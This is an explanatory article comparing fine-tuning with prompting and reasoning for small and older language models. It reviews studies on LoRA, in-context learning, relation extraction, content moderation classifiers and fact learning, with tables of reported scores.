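# When fine-tuning small or older language models helps more than careful prompting, and when newer reasoning models make it unnecessary

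## What do fine-tuning, prompting and reasoning each change in a language model?

A language model writes text by assigning a probability to every possible next piece of a passage, picking one, adding it and repeating. People who want a model to do a particular job, such as sorting customer emails or writing code for an uncommon library, have two main ways to adapt it. They can train it further on examples of the job, which is fine-tuning, or put instructions, examples and documents into its prompt, the text it receives. Small or older models often perform much better with fine-tuning than with prompting alone, while large newer models often do as well or better with just a prompt. This pattern is least reliable for code in "no-resource" languages, those with almost no code in the model's training data.

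### From predicting text to following instructions

A language model processes text as tokens, which are short words, parts of longer words and punctuation marks. Its weights, or parameters, are the numbers it uses to calculate probabilities for the next token from the tokens so far. They are stored in large matrices, and running the model consists mostly of multiplying by them. A "7B" model has seven billion weights. "Small" here means up to about 32 billion weights, a size that an organisation can train and run itself.

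Pre-training is the first stage of training, in which a program goes through an enormous body of text and adjusts the model's weights a little at a time to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. According to *LoRA Without Regret*, an article from the AI company Thinking Machines, the leading models have more than a trillion parameters and are trained on tens of trillions of tokens. The Allen Institute for AI and several universities published every stage of training for a smaller family of models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a 32B model from that family, which was trained on about 5.5 trillion tokens of general text, then 100 billion chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, then another 100 billion to accustom it to long documents. This took about 47 days on a cluster of up to 1,024 processors.

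Pretraining produces a base model, which is awkward to use. It may respond to a question with more questions, since many web pages look like that. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) attributed the problem to the training goal, because predicting the next token of a web page is different from following a user's instructions. Their team at OpenAI first trained GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with answers written by contractors. Contractors then ranked competing outputs, and the team trained a second model to predict the rankings. Finally, the team trained GPT-3 to produce answers that the second model scored highly. The result was an instruct model, and raters preferred its 1.3B version to the original 175B GPT-3.

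The same experiment included an early comparison of training and prompting. Raters preferred the 175B instruct model to the plain 175B model about 85% of the time. When the researchers gave the plain model a prompt with solved examples, raters still preferred the instruct model about 71% of the time, so the better prompt narrowed the gap but left most of it.

Developers still follow roughly this route, so every instruct model has already had a good deal of fine-tuning from its maker. Below, "without fine-tuning" means without further training on the user's own task.

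### What fine-tuning does to the weights

Supervised fine-tuning starts from pairs of an input x and a target answer y, for example an email and the label that a clerk gave it. The aim, as Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, write it, is to maximise the log-probability of each target token given the input and the target tokens before it. Training software usually minimises the same quantity with the sign reversed and averages it over the T target tokens:

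L = −(1/T) · Σₜ log P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Suppose the target answer has three tokens, to which the model gives probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. Their negative natural logarithms are 0.11, 0.69 and 2.30, and the average of these, the loss L, is about 1.03. In one gradient step, the training program calculates how a slight increase in each weight would change the loss, then moves each weight a small distance in the direction that lowers it. The third token has the most influence on the update because the model gave it so little probability. If the step raises that probability from 0.1 to 0.13 and leaves the other two unchanged, the loss drops to about 0.95. Training repeats this over many batches of examples.

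A related method, further pre-training, uses the same loss on raw text or code from a new domain. Every token is a target, since the data isn't split into questions and answers.

Changing all the weights of a large model takes a great deal of memory and leaves a full-sized copy behind for each task. Hu and colleagues proposed a cheaper way, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which replaces each chosen weight matrix W with

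W′ = W + (α/r)BA

W stays frozen, and training changes only the two thin matrices A and B. A W of 4,096 by 4,096 holds about 16.8 million weights. At a rank r of 16, A is 16 by 4,096 and B is 4,096 by 16, so together they hold 131,072 numbers, less than 1% of the original. A reduces 4,096 incoming values to 16 and B expands them back to 4,096, so any correction learned in training has to pass through those 16 values. The constant α sets the strength of the correction, and dividing by r reduces the need to search for new training settings when the rank changes. B starts at zero, so the adapted model begins as an exact copy of the original. After training, an engineer can add the correction to W, and the model then runs no slower than before. Hu and colleagues calculated that a hundred adapted versions of GPT-3 would need about 354 gigabytes of storage, against 35 terabytes for a hundred full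 copies.

Thinking Machines tested LoRA at ranks from 1 to 512 on several open models and found that it matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized sets of instruction and reasoning examples. It fell behind once the data exceeded what the added matrices could store, so it is a poor fit for further pre-training on a large body of text. Results also depend on which layers are adapted. Hu and colleagues adapted only the attention matrices, which govern how tokens draw on one another, and many later projects copied them. Thinking Machines got clearly better results by adapting the other large layers, even with the same number of trained parameters. A disappointing LoRA result may therefore come from the set-up rather than from fine-tuning itself.

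Reinforcement fine-tuning does without fixed target answers. As OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* guide explains, the model produces several answers to each question, a grading program scores them, and the training algorithm shifts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. In the guide's example a model answers questions about a company's security policy. Half the score depends on whether its verdict matches the reference exactly, and a second model marks the written explanation for the other half. The method can only amplify what already happens now and then. A model that never succeeds at a task gives the grader nothing to reward, and OpenAI warns that training of this kind cannot lift it from zero. (OpenAI is closing its own service: OpenAI's *Deprecations* page gives 6 January 2027 as the day when existing customers lose the ability to start new training jobs. Open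 models do not depend on it.)

The answers in a training set can come from a larger "teacher" model instead of people. Training a smaller model on them is called distillation. Freire, Andaló and Detlefsen (2026), in *Exploring different approaches to customize language models for domain-specific text-to-code generation*, had GPT-4o write more than 20,000 programming exercises with solutions in each of three areas of Python, for about $374 in all. They removed exercises with broken syntax or calls to nonexistent functions, and trained models of 1 and 1.3 billion parameters on the rest. Code can pass both filters and still be wrong, so the smaller models can learn the teacher's subtler mistakes.

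### What prompting and reasoning do instead

A prompt leaves the model's weights unchanged, and its effect ends with the request. When a model learns a task from its prompt, researchers call it in-context learning. The prompt can contain only instructions (zero-shot prompting) or add a few solved examples (few-shot prompting). It can also include material that a search program found for that request, which is called retrieval. Freire and colleagues retrieved from the same exercises they used for training. For each new problem, software found the most similar exercises and added them to the prompt.

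The context window, the maximum number of tokens a model can process at once, limits how much a prompt can contain. The exercises in that study averaged a little over 500 tokens, so about fifteen would fill the roughly 8,000-token window of StarCoder, one of the two small models, and leave no room for the question. Fine-tuning used about 20,000 exercises. Newer models have much larger windows, but even Olmo 3's 65,000 tokens would hold only about 125 such exercises.

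*From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting* (2026) describes prompting as a search within the set of behaviours that some prompt could bring out of a model with fixed weights, and fine-tuning as a change to that set. This distinction is hard to apply because nobody can list every behaviour that a model could show. When a prompt fails, the prompt may be a bad one, or there may be no prompt that brings out the behaviour. The two methods also combine, since a fine-tuned model still gets its task through a prompt.

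Reasoning adds computation at answer time. A reasoning model writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers, and uses the steps it has already written to predict the next. This lets it break a problem into parts and sometimes catch its own errors. It also makes answers slower and more expensive, which is why Ettinger and colleagues released an Instruct version of Olmo 3 for quick replies alongside the Think version that reasons.

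A model's tendency to reason does come from its weights, though. Ettinger and colleagues trained the Think models on more than two million prompts, with much of the accompanying reasoning written by larger reasoning models, and then applied reinforcement learning. The 32B model scored 66.2% on a 2025 American mathematics competition after the supervised stage and 78.1% after the longest run of reinforcement learning. When a reasoning model makes fine-tuning unnecessary for a user, it is partly because the developer has already done a lot of it.

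Researchers can separate the effect of a model's trained weights from the effect of the reasoning it writes before answering. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, a 2026 study of the 7B Olmo 3 models, runs the Think versions both normally and with an empty block in place of the written reasoning. The weights are the same in both runs, so any difference in the output comes from the written reasoning.

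Software around the model can also add to its input without changing its weights. With execution feedback, a program runs the code that the model wrote and returns the error messages so the model can try again. A coding agent goes further by editing files, running programs and acting on the results over many steps.

### Three comparisons that studies often mix

"Fine-tuning beat prompting" can mean at least three things. The claim may concern one model before and after training, or a fine-tuned small model against a prompted large one, or two options that cost the same. Invented scores show how the answers can part company. Suppose a company wants to sort customer emails and tests four options, with the cost of any training spread over a year's emails:

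| Option (invented figures) | Emails sorted correctly | Cost per 1,000 emails |
|---|---|---|
| Small model, prompted | 58% | $0.10 |
| Same small model, fine-tuned | 81% | $0.15 |
| Medium-sized newer model, prompted | 74% | $0.15 |
| Large reasoning model, prompted | 88% | $4.00 |

Fine-tuning raises the small model's score by 23 points, but the fine-tuned model still scores 7 points below the large reasoning model. At a budget of 15 cents per thousand emails, fine-tuning leads by 7 points. A paper could accurately report any one of these comparisons, and a hurried reader could mistake it for one of the others.

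Comparing a model's scores before and after training isolates the effect of training. *How Small Can You Go?* (2026) tested eight models of 270 million to 8 billion parameters on extracting merchant details from records of financial transactions, using two different prompts with each model before and after LoRA training. All sixteen combinations of model and prompt improved, by between 0.208 and 0.921 on F1, a score from 0 to 1 that rises when a model finds the right items and falls when it returns wrong ones. The size of the gain depends partly on how well the prompt is written, since one of the two prompts did better than the other for six of the eight untrained models. A gain of 0.9 over a model that could barely do the task also does not show whether a company should train that model or rent a better one.

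A fine-tuned small model is sometimes more accurate than both its prompted version and a much newer model. In *A Small Model Asks Better*, He, Popa and Danilevsky (2026) tested whether models can tell when a user's question is too ambiguous to answer. IBM's 3B Granite model got 64.8% right with a prompt and 96.6% after LoRA training on about 3,500 examples. With the same prompt, GPT-4o got 79.4% and the much newer GPT-5.6 Sol got 73.1%. GPT-5.6 Sol caught nearly all the ambiguous questions but also flagged many that the conversation had already made clear. Part of the task is knowing which questions this dataset counts as ambiguous, and the training examples teach that.

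As with the invented emails, the results for essay marking were mixed. Fine-tuning nearly doubled a small model's score, but a large model scored higher with no training on the task. *When Rubrics Change* (2026) tests models on grading student essays by criteria that were absent from the training data. It reports macro F1, which gives rare grades the same weight as common ones. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, scored 0.222 with a prompt and 0.353 after fine-tuning. It reached 0.431 when training also included human grades for the test essays on other criteria. Prompted GPT-5 scored 0.450, and its lead was wider on accuracy, at 53.2% against 47.0%.

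How well a small model compares with a large one depends a lot on which large model is chosen. In *Best of Both Worlds* (2026), a fine-tuned RoBERTa, a small text model from 2019, beats GPT-3.5. OpenAI had scheduled GPT-3.5 for shutdown in October 2026, so the result is weak evidence of how a current model would do with the same prompt. *Architecture-Sensitive Supervised Fine-Tuning for Screen-Conditioned Action Prediction* (2026) uses stronger models for comparison. On predicting actions from screens, a fine-tuned 8B model scored 0.783 for similarity to the reference answers, against 0.482 for GPT-5.5 and 0.459 for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. However, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were tested zero-shot, and a similarity score probably favours a model that has trained on answers in the same style. Fine-tuning alone also did not ensure a high score, as a different base model trained on the same data reached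 only about 0.44.

A fair comparison of the computation used by fine-tuning and prompting has to include training as well as answering, so the result depends on how many answers are needed. *MELABenchv1* (2025), a study of Maltese, estimates that training mT5-Small, a small text model, took about 7.2 × 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations, and that each answer afterwards takes about 7.1 × 10⁹. Training therefore took as much computation as about a million answers. If a prompted large model needed a thousand times as many operations per answer, fine-tuning the small one would save computation overall only after roughly a thousand answers, so a team with fifty documents to process would use less by prompting.

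## Why do weaker models gain more from training than from examples in the prompt?

Solved examples in the prompt usually help a small model a little, while training on the same kind of examples can help it a great deal. Larger models tend to gain more from the prompt and less from training. There are four common explanations: in-context learning improves with model size, a prompt holds too few examples, training is good at fixing the ways small models fail, and strong models have little room left to improve. Each has some support but explains a different part of the pattern. For instance, limited room for improvement can explain why strong models gain less from training than weak ones do, but not why weak models gain less from prompting than from training.

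### Larger models learn more from a prompt

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, reports average scores on 42 benchmarks for models with up to 175 billion parameters. Scores without examples in the prompt rose steadily with model size, and scores with examples rose faster, so examples helped the larger models more. Small models can gain very little from examples. In *Small Language Models* (2024), a survey, five examples raised scores by 2.1% on average. The gain grew with model size, and some small models did worse with examples than without.

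Those benchmarks contain ordinary language tasks, which may have appeared in a model's pre-training data. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by using invented languages, each a set of strings (of digits, for example) that follow a fixed grammar. The study gave sample strings to 18 open base models of 0.5 to 13 billion parameters, either as training data or in the prompt. It then measured how well each model's probabilities separated new correct strings from copies containing one error, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. After training on about 512 strings, every model scored above 0.99. With up to 32 strings in the prompt, model-family averages ranged from 0.59 for Llama 3 to 0.78 for Qwen and Mistral.

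Size accounted for only part of that spread. The 0.5B Qwen model was among the better in-context learners, Llama 3.1 8B was among the worst, and Mistral's 7B model beat its 12B one. Prompting also suffered more than training did when the strings used tokens that are rare in pre-training data. How well a model learns from its prompt therefore seems to depend on its pre-training as well as its size, but Ghosh and colleagues leave most of the difference between families unexplained.

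Fine-tuning also works much better than examples in the prompt for some very small, old models. Raja and Vats (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization and Representation Stability in Small LMs*, tested three models from the GPT-2 family, which dates from 2019, on whether film reviews were positive or negative. The models got 48.5%, 49.5% and 53.5% right with five examples in the prompt, and 82.0%, 85.5% and 87.0% after fine-tuning, gains of 33.5 to 36 points.

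This is weak evidence about current models. The three models tested have only about 80 to 350 million parameters and had no instruction training. The 53.5% accuracy from prompting is within the range of chance on a test set of 200 reviews, where guessing would get about 50%, so the prompt had no detectable effect. Five full-length reviews would also probably overflow GPT-2's context window of 1,024 tokens. It is also unclear how much training data was used. Raja and Vats write that both methods used the same five reviews, but they also describe a training set of 800, and accuracy above 80% after training on five reviews would be surprising.

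### Training uses more examples, and uses them repeatedly

As the StarCoder example showed, a prompt can hold far fewer examples than a training set. Newer context windows fit many more examples than older ones, so researchers can test whether the number of examples is what limits prompting.

Andreakis, Blackwell and colleagues (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Be Fine-Tuned to Reliably Reason about Cardinal Directions?*, ran such a test on Gemma 3 1B, a small instruct model from Google. Their benchmark has 5,760 questions, built from six templates by varying the directions, pronouns and verbs. A typical question describes somebody walking south along the east shore of a lake and asks where the lake is (to the west). Guessing at random among the eight possible directions would be right 12.5% of the time.

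| Gemma 3 1B | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No examples | 4.4% |
| 16 examples in the prompt | 11.4% |
| 400 examples in the prompt | 20.0% |
| Fine-tuned on about 4,500 examples | 100% |

The 400 examples took up about 14,000 tokens. All 4,500 training examples would have needed more than 150,000, several times what this model can process. More examples probably wouldn't have helped anyway. In one variant of the experiment, the 400 examples covered all eight answers equally, but the model still answered "south" to 3,380 of 4,800 questions. Andreakis and colleagues think the long prompt overwhelmed the model's attention mechanism. Their counts are consistent with that explanation but don't test it.

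Adding examples to the prompt does sometimes close the gap between smaller and larger models. *Test-Time Adaptation via Many-Shot Prompting* (2026) compares 8B and 70B Llama models on Banking77, a dataset of bank customers' queries in 77 categories. The 70B model did better with small and moderate numbers of examples, but the 8B model caught up as the prompt grew, and the 70B model got worse at the largest prompt size tested.

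Training also gets more out of each example. Ghosh and colleagues gave both methods the same strings, and training still worked better for most models of around 7B, although Qwen, Mistral and Llama 2 came close with prompting alone. Training could make up to 50 passes over the strings, and the Llama 3 models did best after a median of 37. Each pass changes the weights further, but repeating the strings in the prompt only took up space and made results worse. In relation extraction, *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026) also found that including solved examples in the training inputs helped a 360M model most, but left it dependent on having such examples at answer time.

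### What training fixes in a small model

Many small models fail before the difficult part of a task because their answers aren't in a form that a program can use. In the merchant study described earlier, *How Small Can You Go?*, all sixteen fine-tuned combinations of model and prompt gave readable output for at least 95.8% of records and the required fields for at least 95.6%. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which covers models that extract data from images of documents, the 256M and 500M models went from total failure to usable output after training. A 7B model gained little because it already handled the required layout well.

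Similarly, in *LLM-as-Jev* (2026), fine-tuning raised a 0.6B model from 22.2% to 60.5% on Banking77, partly by teaching it to answer in the expected form. A 4B model could already answer in that form, and full fine-tuning helped it little outside the business areas covered by the training data.

Format can't be the whole explanation, since a prompt can teach format too. In the direction test, sixteen examples taught the 1B model to reply with a single lowercase word but didn't teach it the rule, and the model did no better than guessing. Without examples, about 72% of its wrong answers copied a direction from the question.

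*Democratizing AI with Small Language Models* (2026) provides direct evidence against the format explanation. The models that gained most had 1.5 to 3 billion parameters and already followed the format closely, but often chose the wrong answer. The smallest models improved but remained weak. The paper's interpretation is that training helped the models tell possible answers apart. With only 108 test questions, each score is uncertain by up to about nine points either way, so the ranking of the gains is less certain than the finding that models with good format control improved.

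Small models may also recognise what they should do but be unable to do it reliably. *Pattern-Driven Evaluation of LLM Code Optimization* (2026) tests whether models can rewrite programs to run faster. After training, a 1.5B Qwen model made the intended change faithfully 96% of the time, up from 29%, and a 32B one 95%, up from 68%. The average speed-up rose from 2.3 to 18.0 times for the small model and from 9.7 to 15.7 times for the large one, so the small model finished ahead. For a 32B reasoning model, faithfulness rose from 65% to 89% but the speed-up hardly changed. The paper takes this as a sign that carrying out the change was the main weakness. That seems plausible, but training may also teach a model to recognise which change to make.

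Whatever training fixes, it often fixes narrowly. Andreakis and colleagues left parts of the benchmark out of the training data to see what the model had learned:

- When they left out particular verbs, such as "unicycling", the model still got every question right.
- When they trained it only on lake questions, it got every question about islands wrong. Someone on the east shore of an island has the sea to the east, and the model had learned to give the opposite direction.
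- When they left north-east and south-west out of the training questions, accuracy on the questions they had held back was 33%.

A prompt with sixteen lake examples caused the same error, so this weakness isn't unique to fine-tuning. Training data still has to include every label and every case where the rule reverses, which is feasible for a task with a small, fixed set of questions. Andreakis and colleagues eventually reached 100% with training questions worded differently from the benchmark's.

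### Strong models have less room to improve

The headroom argument is mostly arithmetic. The gain from training is the score after training minus the score before, so if models of every size end up near the same ceiling, the ones that start lower gain more.

In the clearest case, *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) trained fourteen base models, from 135M to 14B parameters, to predict the choices people made in 160 psychology experiments. They scored each model by the average negative log-probability it gave to the choice a person actually made, so lower is better. Training improved Qwen3 0.6B by 0.203, from 0.731 to 0.528, and Qwen3 14B by 0.138, from 0.647 to 0.509. This raised the probability given to the real choice from about 48% to 59% for the small model and from about 52% to 60% for the large one, so the two finished almost level. Some human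 choices are unpredictable, which probably limits how well any model can score.

A ceiling like this exists only for material close to the training data. Oh and Gobet tested eight of their models on eighteen experiments that were not in that data. The models' scores differed by at most 0.028 on the familiar experiments and by up to 0.244 on the new ones, where the largest model in each family was clearly the best. Fine-tuning had nearly removed the advantage of size on the familiar experiments but kept most of it on the new ones. On other tasks, larger models keep a small advantage even on familiar material. In *Instruction-Tuning Large Language Models with Medical Classification Data Improves ICD Coding* (2025), where models assign standard codes to German tumour diagnoses, training narrowed the gap between small and large models without closing it.

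Why size helps on new tasks is still conjecture. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a textbook, describes an early instruction-tuning experiment in which researchers left one type of task, such as translation, out of the training set and then tested the model on it. Training on the other tasks improved performance on the missing one in models of 68 and 137 billion parameters, but made it worse in models of 8 billion or fewer. The researchers suggested that small models use up their capacity on the tasks they train on. They did not measure capacity, and the results of Ghosh and colleagues fit the idea poorly. After training on one invented language, a model could handle only the most similar new one, and the same was true when the samples were in its prompt.

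### Reasoning usually pays off more in larger models

Reasoning could in principle give a small model another way to compensate. Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) tested how much this depends on size in *Scale or Reason?*, a revision of *When Does Reasoning Matter?* (2025). They had a teacher model, the 235B Qwen3, answer the same prompts once with its reasoning mode on and once with it off. They then trained separate copies of Qwen2.5 base models on each set of answers, at five sizes from 0.5B to 14B, and ran them on 18 benchmarks. Because the teacher and the prompts were the same, any difference in scores between two copies of the same size should come from the written reasoning.

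All of these models are fine-tuned, so the study doesn't compare training with prompting. The table gives average scores after training on 1.3 million general-purpose examples.

| Model size | Open-ended maths, direct answers | Open-ended maths, with reasoning | General multiple choice, direct answers | General multiple choice, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 17.7 | 22.4 | 49.6 | 43.5 |
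| 1.5B | 24.1 | 43.7 | 65.2 | 65.0 |
| 3B | 39.9 | 55.4 | 72.0 | 75.6 |
| 7B | 45.0 | 66.3 | 79.1 | 84.2 |
| 14B | 53.6 | 74.7 | 82.3 | 90.4 |

Reasoning generally helped most on open-ended questions, which have no answer choices. It raised the 0.5B model's score by 16.4 points on general open-ended questions (not shown in the table) but by only 4.7 on open-ended maths, and lowered it by 6.1 on general multiple choice. Losses were larger when the training data was all mathematics. In that case, reasoning cut the 0.5B model's score on general open-ended questions from 31.8 to 8.2, while the 14B model lost under two points. The reasoning was 1.5 to 2 times as long for wrong answers as for right ones, and the smaller models often followed dead ends or restated the problem.

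In the original abstract, Boizard and colleagues emphasised that reasoning models often matched or beat much larger ones that answered directly. Reasoning models do have the advantage at equal size, and the 3B reasoning model beats the direct 14B model on open-ended maths. The revised version also takes computation into account. Reasoning answers were 5 to 20 times as long, so the same computation could train and run a larger model without reasoning. With computation held equal, direct answers usually did better, except on open-ended tasks with models of 7B and above. In law, code and physics, too, the form of the question predicted the value of reasoning better than the subject did. Including reasoning in a quarter to a half of the training examples was enough to get most of the benefit. Boizard and colleagues did not test models above 14B, or reasoning learned through reinforcement learning.

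### Facts are harder to train in than formats

So far, small models have gained more from training than from examples in the prompt, but most of the evidence comes from tasks where the test resembles the training data. Teaching a model new facts is different because people expect to use those facts in ways the training text didn't spell out.

In a 2025 Google DeepMind study, *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues compared fine-tuning with putting the same facts in the prompt. They invented the facts so that pre-training could not help. One dataset describes fictional celebrities in sentences that give the name first and then the description, such as that Daphne Barrington directed a certain film. The test gives the description and asks which of four names it fits. With the whole dataset in the prompt, Gemini 1.5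 Flash answered almost perfectly. After fine-tuning on the same sentences, it got almost none right, far worse than guessing.

The training loss explains much of this. It measures only how well the model predicts the next token, so a sentence that begins with the name trains the model to produce the description from the name, but not the name from the description. The dataset also contained other celebrities whose names did appear after their descriptions, and the fine-tuned model always chose names it had seen in that position. When the sentences are in its prompt, the model has access to both halves of a fact at once and can use them in either order.

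Putting the information in the prompt also worked better than fine-tuning for simple logical inferences, such as concluding that all troffs are yomps from "all troffs are glons" and "all glons are yomps." The advantage was smaller on a richer set of 2,200 short articles about 110 made-up categories. Plain fine-tuning got some reversals right on this set, perhaps because other facts in the articles implied the same answer. When the articles gave only one fact about a category, both methods did poorly at inferring the rest.

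The advantage of context over fine-tuning depends on the model. When Lampinen and colleagues repeated the test with the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, context did worse than plain fine-tuning on some kinds of question, including logical inference. So the usual advice to put facts in the prompt may fail for a weak model, for the same reason that solved examples do. These results all come from Gemini 1.5 models and mostly from tests with nonsense words, which seemed to make context less effective.

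To improve fine-tuning on facts, Lampinen and colleagues had a model read the facts in its prompt and write out rephrasings, reversals and other consequences, which they added to the training data. Fine-tuning on this larger set matched or beat putting the facts in the prompt on many of the tests, and it beat plain fine-tuning at both model sizes. The added sentences stated outright what the original ones only implied, without containing new information.

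Later work suggests that training on added inferences helps only with the kinds of inference included in the training data. In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (2026), this method failed completely when the facts had a new structure. Teaching the model to reason helped in some cases, because the model could propose several names and check each against what it had learned, but pure reversals remained difficult.

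Formats and procedures are easier to train because one pattern applies to every input. *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (2026) gives an example from a small artificial setting. A model had learned facts about many subjects in pre-training, but could retrieve them only when the grammar of the text signalled which kind of fact to give. Fine-tuning on some of the subjects taught it to infer the kind of fact from examples in its prompt, and it could then retrieve facts it already held about the other subjects in the same way.

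This suggests using training for the form of an answer, the labels and the steps of a procedure, and using the prompt for facts, especially ones that change. Prompting can work better even for procedures when examples are scarce. Lampinen and colleagues invented a set of rules for rewriting mathematical expressions and found that prompting generally did better than training when there were only a few examples. Adding examples to the prompt changed little, while fine-tuning kept improving with more examples. If a small model must hold new facts in its weights, the training text should state each fact in every direction users are likely to ask about it.

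## How well do fine-tuned small models do on narrow, stable tasks?

On narrow tasks with plenty of labelled examples, fine-tuned small models usually do at least as well as much larger prompted models. A task is narrow if its answers take a limited set of forms, such as a label, the name of a tool or a workflow in a fixed notation. It is stable if the rules for a right answer seldom change. As in the earlier comparisons, the results depend heavily on which models are compared. The largest gaps come from studies that compared the small models with models that were years old or were given only a short instruction. In the best-matched comparison, from Airbnb, the fine-tuned model was about as accurate as the large models, and far faster and cheaper.

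### Checking what users write

Airbnb screens content for violations of its pricing and payment transparency policy before publishing it. The system handles thousands of requests a minute and must return a score within 200 milliseconds. Gibson and Elmalaha, in *Frontier quality at 1% of the cost*, describe how the company fine-tuned Gemma4-E2B, an open model with 2 billion effective parameters, on hundreds of thousands of its own examples. They then compared it with other models on 10,000 examples held out from training.

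Training raised the small model's F1 from 0.563 to 0.902. The comparison included two recent frontier models, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, though neither was its developer's strongest. With a prompt of about 400 words, GPT-6.1 Sol caught 96% of the violations, and 82% of the items it flagged were real violations, for an F1 of about 0.88. Gibson and Elmalaha also tried a 2,700-word prompt that described each kind of violation and gave worked examples and common false alarms. It raised the frontier models' scores by one to three points, enough to roughly match the fine-tuned model. Letting them reason for longer made no meaningful difference. Models fast enough for the job gained only a little from the longer prompt and stayed well behind.

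The frontier models were too slow for the job, regardless of their accuracy. They typically took about 900 milliseconds to answer, compared with 35 for the fine-tuned model. The slowest 1% of their answers took several seconds, while the fine-tuned model answered 99% of requests within about 85 milliseconds. At thousands of requests a minute, the frontier models also cost around a hundred times as much as renting the single processor the small model needs, though they would be cheaper at only a few requests a minute. These figures exclude the cost of labelling examples and training.

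The fine-tuned model also returns a probability instead of a yes or no, so Airbnb can raise the cut-off if the system blocks too many legitimate posts. With GPT-6.1 Sol, Airbnb would have to rewrite the prompt and test it again.

Airbnb is reporting on its own system. It chose the task, built the training software and supplied the labels, and outsiders would need its users' content to repeat the test. The scoring also slightly favoured models that return a probability, because Gibson and Elmalaha tried every cut-off on the test examples and reported the best F1. They say plain accuracy ranks the models almost identically, so the advantage probably matters little. Still, the 0.902 score is better read as matching the frontier models than as beating them.

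OpenAI expressed a similar view of trained classifiers in 2025, while promoting an alternative to them. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that a traditional classifier learns from thousands of labelled examples and is not given the written policy behind the labels. The gpt-oss-safeguard models, which have 20 and 120 billion parameters, receive the policy in their prompt and reason about how it applies before giving a verdict, so a company can change its rules by editing the text. These models are also fine-tuned, but to apply whatever policy they are given. OpenAI had already built an internal tool of this kind, called Safety Reasoner, by rewarding a model for matching the judgements of human experts.

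OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) compares these two models with the models they were fine-tuned from and with GPT-5 in its reasoning mode. In the hardest test, each model received several policies at once and scored a point only if it judged the text correctly under all of them.

| Model | Right on all policies at once | F1 on OpenAI's 2022 moderation set | F1 on ToxicChat, a set of chatbot queries |
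|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |

Training raised the 20B model's score on the multi-policy test by 11.5 points, to the same level as GPT-5. Even so, OpenAI wrote that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled samples can still do better than gpt-oss-safeguard, and that a dedicated classifier may be worth the effort for more complex risks. OpenAI gave no scores to support this, but the claim carries some weight because it counts against the product the company was releasing.

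OpenAI recommends reasoning from a written policy when the rules change quickly, when labelled samples are scarce, when the subject is too subtle for a small classifier, or when a good explanation matters more than speed. In its own products, small, fast classifiers pick out relevant content on subjects such as biology and self-harm, and Safety Reasoner then reviews it. In some launches, OpenAI used as much as 16% of its total computation on this reasoning.

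### Finding relations between people, places and things

Relation extraction means identifying how two things named in a sentence are connected, such as one person being another's sibling. *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* covers nine relation extraction datasets, seven from news, Wikipedia and similar sources and two from literary and biographical text. Each dataset has its own list of 4 to 268 permitted relations. Christou and Tsoumakas fine-tuned five models of 360 million to 3 billion parameters with a form of LoRA, using up to 200,000 examples per run. Each run took less than a day on one consumer graphics card.

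On the seven general sets, GPT-5.4 averaged an F1 of 0.69 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did slightly worse, at 0.66. A fine-tuned 0.5B Qwen model reached 0.83 and a 3B Llama model 0.84. The gap was wider on the two literary sets, where the best 3B model scored 0.83, compared with 0.58 for GPT-5.4 and 0.53 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The frontier models were fairly recent, but their prompts listed the permitted relations without any solved examples, and GPT-5.4 ran at its default setting, which produces no written reasoning. Scoring required an exact match with the expected label. On the literary sets, GPT-5.4 gave a permitted label only 87% of the time, against more than 99% for the small models, so some of its errors were in the form of the answer. Christou and Tsoumakas dropped Gemini 2.5 Pro from the comparison because it almost never gave a permitted label on the general sets, which suggests a problem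 with the set-up more than with the model's understanding of English.

The source of the labels also matters. GPT-4o labeled the fiction set, one of the two literary sets, so a model trained on those labels partly learns GPT-4o's habits. The small models led by more than 40 points there. On the other literary set, which has biographical sentences annotated by humans, they led by about 8 points (0.92 against 0.83 for GPT-5.4). They still led after the researchers removed test sentences that also appeared in the training data, about 23% of the total.

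RoBERTa, the small text model from 2019, scored 0.83 on the general sets after training on each of them. It can only choose among labels it has trained on, but that is all this task requires. The small generative models therefore probably owed their scores mostly to the labelled examples, not to a special ability to identify relations. Further pre-training the 3B Llama model on about 80 million tokens of literature before fine-tuning changed its scores by no more than 0.002.

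The researchers made two versions of the training set. Both trained the model to produce the correct relation for each sentence, but one put two solved examples before the sentence. After training, the researchers could also include or omit two solved examples in the prompt. The table gives average F1 for three combinations of training and prompting, leaving out two training runs that failed for unusual reasons.

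| Model size | No examples in training inputs or prompt | Two in training inputs, none in prompt | Two in training inputs and in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 billion parameters | 0.647 | 0.373 | 0.778 |
| 3 billion parameters | 0.817 | 0.679 | 0.823 |

Training on inputs that contained examples made the smallest models dependent on those examples. Without examples in the prompt, they scored 0.27 lower than models that had never trained with examples (middle column), and putting the examples back raised their scores by 0.41. The 0.13 gain between the first and last columns therefore doesn't mean they learned more from training. The 3B models gained almost nothing from the same training and also became dependent on the examples.

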